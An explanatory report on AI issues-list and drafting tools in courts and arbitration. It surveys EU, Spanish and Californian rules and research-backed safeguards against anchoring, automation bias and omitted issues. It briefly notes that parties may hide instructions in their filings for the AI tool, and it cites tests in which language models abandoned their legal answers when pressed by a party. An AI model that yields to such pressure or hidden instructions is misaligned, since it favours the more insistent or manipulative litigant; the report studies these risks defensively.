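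One of the exempt tools does almost the same work as an issues list, but after the judge has written a draft. It compares the draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft seems to have missed. It must not suggest answers or assess anyone's credibility. In the roof case, if the roofer had pleaded that an aerial fitter walked on the new tiles and the judge had forgotten to address this, the tool could flag it as an open question.

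There is good reason to treat this tool more leniently, because a judge who has written a draft has already worked out the issues and can't take the tool's list as the starting point. The tool also helps the judge catch omissions.

However, the exemption may not cover the most important omission in the roof case. The Commission's example concerns questions of fact, and issue 2 is a question of law. The Commission also says that an improvement to finished work should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. If the tool reminded the judge of issue 2 and the roofer won £3,000 more as a result, the reminder would have changed the parties' economic position. On a strict reading, the exemption would therefore be least certain when a reminder changed the outcome.

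### Lists that feed a draft

A supplier whose issues list qualifies for the exemption on its own can still lose the exemption by connecting the list to other components. The Commission assesses linked components, including AI agents that pass work to each other, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision.

LexisNexis's Judicial Workflow writes a draft opinion from the issues list the judge has approved, and the American Arbitration Association's tool goes from key issues to a draft award. If EU courts or arbitrators used these products, the list and the draft would be treated as parts of one system, and the draft would make the whole system high-risk. For arbitration, the high-risk entry applies only where the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an award normally does.

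The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding. A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

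### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk court tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed them until 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a tool that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on how suppliers manage quality. Until December 2027, then, a European court that buys an issues-list tool has to rely mainly on other rules, including its own country's.

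### Spain's rules on drafts

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 covers both working papers and draft decisions. The consolidated text in the official gazette, BOE (2023), distinguishes automated from assisted procedural acts. Software may complete simple steps on its own, such as numbering the pages of a file, if they need no legal interpretation. For anything more complex, it may produce a full or partial draft to support a decision.

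Article 57 allows the system to generate such a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it. Under the article, the draft has no force as a decision until the judge or other responsible official approves the final text and takes responsibility for it.

The condition about the user's wishes is useful because it lets a Spanish judge read the pleadings and work out the issues before asking for a draft. The decree doesn't require that order, though, so a judge in a hurry could ask for the draft first.

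The Consejo General del Poder Judicial, which governs Spain's judiciary, adopted its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* in January 2026, when regional and national authorities were already developing tools to draft judgments. Judges may use only AI tools from the justice authorities or the council, which audits the authorities' tools. They may try other tools for background study if all the information comes from open sources, but may never enter case data into them. A Spanish judge therefore can't paste the roofer's claim into a public chatbot and ask for a list of issues.

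A judge may use an official tool to analyse and structure material from the case file to help in studying the case. Outlines, summaries and internal working drafts are also acceptable if they don't decide anything or replace the judge's own writing. An issues list for the judge's private use seems to fit this description well.

The judge must carry out a personal, complete and critical review of a draft decision. The instruction also forbids judges from delegating the assessment of facts or evidence, or the interpretation of the law, to AI. A draft may therefore include a proposed finding on the text message, but the judge must assess the message independently before adopting the finding. Breaking the rules can lead to disciplinary action.

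The review duty applies to draft decisions and to any AI text that goes into a decision. It doesn't expressly apply to an outline that stays in the judge's notes. Suppose the tool's outline omits issue 2, and the judge writes the whole judgment personally. The decision contains no AI text, so the judge has nothing to review under that duty, although the omission may have cost the roofer £3,000.

Another part of the instruction could close this gap. It prohibits judges from using AI results that directly or indirectly condition their freedom of judgement. Taken literally, however, this ban would also cover the drafts that the instruction allows, because the experiments on anchoring suggest that almost any draft can influence its reader. The council probably meant a stronger form of pressure, but it didn't say how much influence is too much.

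### A ban on delegating findings

ADR Services, the Californian arbitration provider, is stricter about findings. According to Kralik's summary, its policy bans delegating factual findings, legal conclusions, decisions about credibility and award drafting to AI. A Spanish judge may start from a tool's draft and review it, but an arbitrator who let a tool draft the award would seem to break the ADR Services policy even after checking every line, because the ban covers the drafting itself.

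The ban on delegating findings is less clear-cut. An arbitrator who asks a tool for a possible finding on the text message, checks the message and rewrites the finding could say they never delegated the decision. Kralik's summary doesn't mention issues lists, so an arbitrator could apparently let a tool choose the questions and then answer each one without AI.

The rules differ more on findings than on issues:

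| Rule | May a tool propose issues? | May a tool propose findings? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | High-risk duties, which probably cover most issues-list tools too |
| Spanish decree and judicial council instruction | Yes, in an internal outline | Yes, in a draft decision | Official tools only, with full personal review of a draft decision |
| Los Angeles pilot | Yes | Yes, in a draft tentative ruling | The judge must review and edit the draft |
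| ADR Services policy | No apparent restriction | No, if the arbitrator delegates the finding | The arbitrator must draft the award |

### When a rule covers only the decision

Kralik argues that California law already reserves judging for people. The state's constitution requires judges to be members of the bar or former judges, and its procedural code refers to their duty to hear and decide cases. Recital 61 and the Spanish instruction are based on the same principle.

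An adjudicator can follow that principle and still work from a poor list. In the roof case, the judge might read all the evidence on issues 1, 3, 4 and 5, reach an independent view on each and write the judgment alone. A human would have made the final decision, but nobody would have decided whether the price cut was binding.

Some older rules of procedure bear on AI-generated issues lists more directly than the newer rules on AI. In India, Order XIV requires the court itself to read the pleadings and frame the issues. A judge who signed an AI tool's list without reading the pleadings would seem to break this rule. Using the tool as a check after framing the issues would be much easier to defend.

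### Telling the parties

California's Judicial Council requires courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI, and according to CalMatters, most of the state's trial courts now have one. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document. The duty to disclose therefore depends on how much of the text AI wrote, even though an AI-generated issues list can determine the outcome of a case without adding any text to the ruling.

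Kralik proposes a broader duty. Judges would have to tell the parties whenever they use a program that "mimics judicial decision making". If choosing the issues counts as part of deciding a case, the two approaches would compare like this:

| Use in the roof case | Los Angeles and Riverside | Kralik's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The court sends the parties the tool's list unchanged | Disclosure | Disclosure |
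| The judge rewords one question before sending the list | Apparently none | Disclosure |
| The judge uses the tool's list in private and writes the whole ruling | None for the ruling | Disclosure |
| The judge searches a legal database for cases on price cuts | None | Probably none |

Under the California policies, a judge can apparently remove the duty to disclose by editing a single sentence. The parties therefore learn least about tools that produce a first draft for editing, which is how Learned Hand describes its product. Kralik's version avoids this problem, but it is unclear which tools it covers. For example, a search engine that ranks cases by their similarity to the pleadings also does a little of a judge's work, and judges would need to know whether to disclose using it.

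Wider disclosure also gives parties more reason to tailor their papers to the AI tool or hide instructions in them. But secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this, and it leaves honest parties unable to object to a list they have never seen.

In the US federal courts, the parties receive a magistrate judge's proposed findings in time to object before the district judge decides. This is stricter than a rule requiring only notice that someone helped, because the parties see the text itself. No such rule applies to law clerks' memos, so a court that regards its AI tool as a clerk can keep the tool's findings private. If the court treated the tool more like a magistrate judge, a party could point out before the ruling that the findings had misread a text message in evidence.

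The Spanish instruction doesn't require judges to tell the parties about a draft either, although the AI Act's duties will apply alongside it from December 2027. Unusually, Article 58 of the decree requires the decision criteria for assisted drafts to be public and objective. Fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating interest on a debt, can easily meet this requirement, but a language model has no comparable list of criteria for choosing issues. The authorities could publish the instructions they give the model and the standard issues it retrieves. The roofer's lawyer could then check them for anything that would prompt the tool to raise whether a price cut was binding.

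## Which safeguards keep the decision with the adjudicator?

Laws and court policies often require a judge to review what an AI tool has written, but they say little about how to do it. A court or arbitral body can choose from at least nine practical safeguards. Researchers have tested few of them on judges, so most of the evidence comes from other people doing similar work:

| Safeguard | Main target | Who took part in the closest tests |
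|---|---|---|
| The adjudicator lists the issues first | Missing issues, anchoring, framing | Lay people and medical experts |
| Both parties check the list | Missing issues, disputed facts listed as agreed | No known test |
| Findings link to the record | Invented or misread facts | Law students |
| The tool writes a list or draft for each side | Framing, one-sided drafts | Lay people |
| The tool reads the papers in both orders | Errors caused by document order | Language models only |
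| The tool drafts after the decision | Anchoring | Judges in China, observed but not tested |
| The court keeps the first output | Hidden influence | No known test |
| The court plants errors | Automation bias | No known test |
| Some cases go ahead without the tool | Hidden influence | Judges, using other kinds of tool |

### The adjudicator's own list

Before opening the tool's list, the adjudicator reads the claim and defence and notes the questions they raise. For the roof case, the note might read "price cut by text? binding? poor work? cause of leak? cost?" If the tool has left out issue 2, the judge can easily see that "binding?" has no match on the tool's list. The judge also starts from their own wording instead of the tool's, which should weaken any anchoring or framing effect.

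Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested a similar order of work on 150 lay people in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases in which all the witness statements pointed the same way. They also saw an assessment of the defendant's guilt, supposedly from an AI system, which was wrong in the third case. About half of them judged each case before seeing the assessment. These are the shares who got the third case right:

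| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no assessment on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's wrong assessment, and then they lost most of that advantage. Of the 74 who judged first, 49 were right before seeing it and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, and the remaining 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, the two groups' final answers were almost equally poor.

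An issues list may be easier to protect than a verdict, because a judge can keep every issue from both lists, whereas the participants had to settle on one answer. A tool's omission of issue 2 is no reason for the judge to cross it out.

Experts can also give up a correct answer when an AI suggests a wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice about 7% of the time. They gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own, and relied on it more under time pressure.

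Deciding first is one of several methods, known as cognitive forcing, that make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such methods with 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI advice in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants.

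The main drawback is that the judge has to spend time reading the pleadings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective forcing methods also tend to frustrate people. A busy judge may therefore write a few vague words and move on. A judge may also become attached to the first list and dismiss a good addition from the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the errors that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. A court could reduce this risk by requiring judges to give a short reason for deleting an issue on either list.

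### The party check

The court sends both sides the issues list, and each can correct it or propose additions. The parties know their own cases and have money at stake, so they may notice an omission that the judge has missed. The court can ask for the paragraph of the pleadings that supports each new issue, to keep the list from growing without limit. The judge then settles any disagreement.

Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), a law firm's article on the American Arbitration Association's tool, gives another reason to let parties check the tool's summaries. Parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments, and this review lets them check whether the tool did.

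But a party will usually report only the omissions that hurt its own case. If the tool leaves out the price cut altogether, the homeowner has £3,000 to lose and should object, while the roofer benefits by staying quiet. If the tool includes the text message but leaves out the question of whether the agreement was binding, only the roofer has a reason to complain. The check therefore works only if both parties can recognise what is missing.

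A homeowner without a lawyer may assume that a tidy list from a court is complete. Asking "Do you agree with this list?" encourages them to say yes. Asking "Is there any other reason why you say you should pay less?" would probably help more. The court should also tell people that they won't lose a pleaded point by failing to object. Otherwise, a homeowner who doesn't notice that the tool left out a point could be treated as having conceded it. The English appeal in *Mervyn* shows that a tribunal can't rely on an unrepresented person's agreement to a list that misses the real dispute.

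Inviting parties to comment on an issues list does not protect a party who is absent. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond, so normally only the company seeking the money would comment on the list. The court also has the least help in finding a defect in these cases. Someone at the court would have to check the list from the absent person's point of view.

In the American Arbitration Association's process, the parties check the summaries but never see the later analysis or the draft award. The association leaves it to the human arbitrator to find and correct any mistakes in the analysis or the draft.

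Letting the parties see the draft would close that gap but would add another round of argument. A short deadline and a rule limiting comments to errors and omissions could shorten the delay, although the losing side would still be tempted to reargue the case.

When a party objects to the tool's output, the court should also start a new run that includes both sides' comments, rather than enter the objection as a reply. Suttle and Lillis gave language models an argument against their first answer in a legal case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it received the facts and the argument afresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own answer. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often in the second situation than in the first. If a model changed its answer whenever a party objected, the more insistent party would have an advantage.

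### Links to the record

If every proposed finding links to the passage behind it, the adjudicator can catch an invented quotation in seconds. Experiments suggest that such links are likely to work when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

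Some findings in the roof case meet that condition. Opening page 12 to see what the roofer wrote is much quicker than searching the bundle. A finding on whether the roofer's work was good enough doesn't meet it, because even with a link to one surveyor's report, the judge still has to weigh that report against the other evidence.

The trial of the Los Angeles debt tool fits this pattern. Worledge and colleagues found that the students' accuracy improved most on requirements that meant searching several pages for specific facts, although the links may not have been the reason.

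Worledge and colleagues cite studies in which fluent explanations without evidence made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A link should therefore open the original page at the relevant sentence, with the surrounding text, instead of showing only the tool's explanation of that sentence.

Links don't help the adjudicator spot a missing issue, and they can make a one-sided finding look well supported. The court could set the tool to add the strongest passage against each finding. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies reduced over-reliance by giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong. For issue 1, the opposing passage might be the roofer's later message, "no, 18 as we said". The adjudicator would then have two passages to read for each finding, and the tool could still select a weak opposing passage.

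### A list or draft for each side

The tool can also write one list as the homeowner's lawyer would and another as the roofer's lawyer would. The homeowner's list might include the question "Did the roofer leave a gap around the chimney?", while the roofer's might include "Has the homeowner proved that poor work caused the leak?" A judge who sees both is less likely to treat either wording as the natural one. The court can also have the tool draft findings from each side's perspective.

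Psychologists call asking why a theory might be wrong "considering the opposite". *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police investigations, cites a review which found that warning investigators about confirmation bias was not enough, and that considering the opposite worked better. But testing rival explanations isn't always enough either. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes an experiment in which people trained to assess witnesses still favoured the side that had supposedly hired them when they scored the evidence.

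The method may sometimes work for a poor reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider two possibilities may simply split the difference. If one draft puts the roof repair at £6,000 and the other at £3,500, a judge might choose £4,750 even though the better evidence supports £3,500. A judge can't split the difference on a yes-or-no issue, such as whether the parties agreed to a price cut.

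With rival drafts, a side can also win because its draft is better written. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. When one side's case was presented in a more manipulative style, for example with jargon or flawed logic, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the change in style had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

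No known study has tested rival issues lists on judges. *The debiasing paradox*, which compares Chinese and American rulings on investment contracts, proposes that judges analyse certain clauses under both contract law and company law before choosing between them. Its authors acknowledge that this is untested. Using rival lists doubles the reading, and both lists could leave out the same issue.

### Papers in both orders

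A court can run the tool twice, with the claim first in one run and the defence first in the other, and compare the outputs. If an issue appears on only one list, the judge checks the pleadings. If both lists include an issue but word it differently, the difference may show that the wording favours one side.

Always putting the defence first would not solve the problem, because models differ in which position they favour. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, seven of their 20 model set-ups showed a statistically significant preference for a position. Two favoured the party presented first and five the party presented second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger models were less sensitive to order, but one of the better ones still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. These tests measured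 choices between two sides or two answers, so they are only indirect evidence about lists.

Two runs cost little, but they are not two independent readers. Suppose the tool leaves out issue 2 in 20% of runs. How often both runs miss it depends on how closely the mistakes are related:

| Correlation between mistakes in the two runs | Both runs miss issue 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
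| 1 (always the same) | 20% |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a majority vote among AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy, because even different models can share errors. If the software can't read a photograph of a text message, changing the order of the papers won't help.

### Drafting after the decision

Judges can avoid being anchored by an AI draft if they decide the issues before seeing one. The judge hears the evidence, writes a short answer and reason for each issue, and only then asks the tool to turn the notes into full findings. Judge Rodriguez works in roughly this order when using AI to draft a ruling.

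A judge who decides a case before asking a language model to draft the reasons may check the draft less critically, because it agrees with them. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, discusses a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who worked this way. The researchers who ran the study warned that judges could easily overlook errors in text that supported their decision. Writing the reasons normally also tests the decision. A judge who tries to explain why "let me think about 15" was a binding offer may discover that it wasn't one. If a tool writes the explanation, it may produce a smooth paragraph that hides the difficulty.

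Committing to a position can also change how a person sees the evidence. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, found that prosecutors were reasonably balanced while deciding whether to bring charges, but were more inclined to confirm guilt afterwards. The effect may be weaker in judges, who do not become advocates for one side as prosecutors do once they charge someone.

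To guard against this, the judge can also run the tool separately, without revealing the conclusion, to list the best points for each side on each issue and any pleaded point that needs an answer. The judge can then compare this list with the draft before signing. The method saves less time than starting from a complete ruling, since the judge has to decide the case before the tool can help with the writing.

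### Keeping the first output

Once a judge has edited a draft, nobody can tell what the tool contributed unless the court has kept the original. The court should save the first output, the instructions and documents the tool received, the model version and the final decision. It should also save any list of issues the judge made beforehand.

Ordinary chatbots are badly suited to keeping the decision with the adjudicator. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out that they show one answer at a time and hide how much the answer might vary. In a 2024 insurance case, Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. The authors argue that his seemingly cautious experiment was fragile and poorly documented, and they recommend software that saves outputs and displays several side by side.

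For sums of money, the records allow a simple calculation that researchers call the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final figure − judge's first figure) ÷ (tool's figure − judge's first figure)

Suppose the judge first puts the repair cost at £3,500, then reads the tool's £6,000 and awards £4,500. The judge has moved £1,000 of the £2,500 gap towards the tool's figure, which is a weight of 0.4, or 40%. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while family doctors in one study of AI cancer-risk estimates moved about 54%. A high weight isn't necessarily bad, because the tool may have found a builder's quotation that the judge missed. But if judges move as far towards wrong figures as towards right ones, they probably aren't checking them.

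The formula doesn't work for yes-or-no findings, or when the judge and the tool start with the same figure. The records also contain confidential drafts, and judges who fear that a losing party will obtain them may use a private chatbot instead. A court would need clear rules on who can see the records and how long to keep them.

### Planted errors

A low rate of corrections may mean either that the tool rarely makes mistakes or that nobody looks for them. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials using RisCanvi, a tool in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully the officials checked.

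In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose planting known mistakes in an AI's output to see whether the user reports them, much as companies send fake scam emails to test their staff. An organisation chooses an error that a competent person should catch, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks that it caused no harm, and explains it to the participants. People who miss the error might get a warning first and training later if necessary.

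A court could run the drill by deleting issue 2 from a list, or by changing "let me think about 15" to "15 is fine" in a summary. Planting such an error in a live case would be reckless, because it might survive into the judgment. When the risk is high, Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate testing environment, even though people may behave differently there. The court could use files from closed cases and tell judges that drills will take place, but not which files contain errors.

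No one has tested the proposal itself, and a few drills reveal little about one person. A judge who misses one planted error in five still has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten. Drills may also make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them towards unmonitored AI tools. If the court plants only false quotations, judges may get much better at checking quotations against their sources without getting better at noticing missing issues.

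### Cases without the tool

The earlier steps don't show whether the tool changes who wins. To find out, a court can randomly choose which judges use it for a period, as in the Pakistani trial, then compare outcomes, awards, appeals and time spent. Each judge should have the tool in every case or in none, because of the problem Raji and Liu described with alternating cases.

If the tool is good, keeping some judges without it harms some litigants. In the Los Angeles trial, students without it missed more defects in debt claims, and in a real court some of those misses would harm debtors. Comparing judges with and without the tool can also understate its influence, because a judge who has read hundreds of its lists may start writing similar ones unaided, and the two groups may swap templates.

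A court can run some checks without involving judges. Worledge and colleagues changed the defendants' names in 155 debt files to suggest different races and genders. The tool's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This test is easy to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model, but it can't detect an error that affects every name equally, such as always missing photographs of text messages.

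### Why public trust is a poor test

The best evidence suggests that the public would not notice if human review became a formality. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

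Participants thought an algorithm alone was less fair than a human, but adding human review closed that gap, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a seminar notice from a Dutch law journal. The researchers varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, and even a brief review was enough. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

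Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that a human signature can make a flawed automated process seem legitimate. The participants were judging descriptions of a process, so people with their own money at stake might be more suspicious. Still, a court can't treat high public confidence or a lack of complaints as evidence that its judges check the tool's work. It needs records, drills and comparisons to show whether they do.

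### The roof case with the text message missing

Suppose the homeowner's defence mentions the price cut, and a photograph of the text message is on page 12 of the bundle. The court's software can't read the photograph, and the tool leaves out the price cut. Its list contains only issues 3, 4 and 5: poor work, the cause of the leak and the cost of repair. All three are accurate. If the work was sound and the price cut was binding, the omission will cost the homeowner £3,000.

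A court that combined the safeguards might proceed like this:

| Step | What happens | Does it catch the missing text message? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge reads the claim and defence and writes a short list, including "price cut by text? binding?" | The judge has now recorded the point |
| 2 | The court runs the tool with the papers in both orders and saves the two lists | No, because neither run can read the photograph |
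| 3 | The judge compares the lists | Yes: two of the judge's questions have no match |
| 4 | Both parties check the combined list | Yes, if the judge missed the point and the homeowner notices |
| 5 | After the hearing, the judge writes a short answer and reason for each issue | Only if a witness or a party mentions the message |
| 6 | The tool drafts findings from those answers, with links to passages for and against | No, if the price is still not on the list |
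| 7 | A separate run, without the judge's answers, looks for pleaded points that the draft doesn't address | Possibly, because the defence mentions the price cut |
| 8 | The court later reviews the saved lists from a sample of cases | Too late for this homeowner, but it may reveal the problem with photographs |

At step 3, the judge uses their own list to spot the omission and restores issues 1 and 2. A member of staff types out the messages so that the tool can process them. At step 4, the roofer can add that the next message reads "no, 18 as we said". At step 6, the judge opens page 12 to check that the draft doesn't present "let me think about 15" as an offer. Planted errors and comparison cases are not used in this dispute, but they help the court find out whether judges carry out steps 3 and 6.

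If the judge skips step 1, the homeowner becomes the main protection. Suppose judges who write their own list miss a point like this in 10% of cases, and homeowners miss it in 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in 3% of cases, compared with 30% without the judge's list. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a badly written defence is hard for the judge to follow and often comes from someone who would struggle to correct a list.

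A homeowner who never answers the claim is in a worse position, because the court would have no defence to read and probably no photograph on page 12. The text message might exist only on two phones, and no step in the procedure would bring it to the judge.
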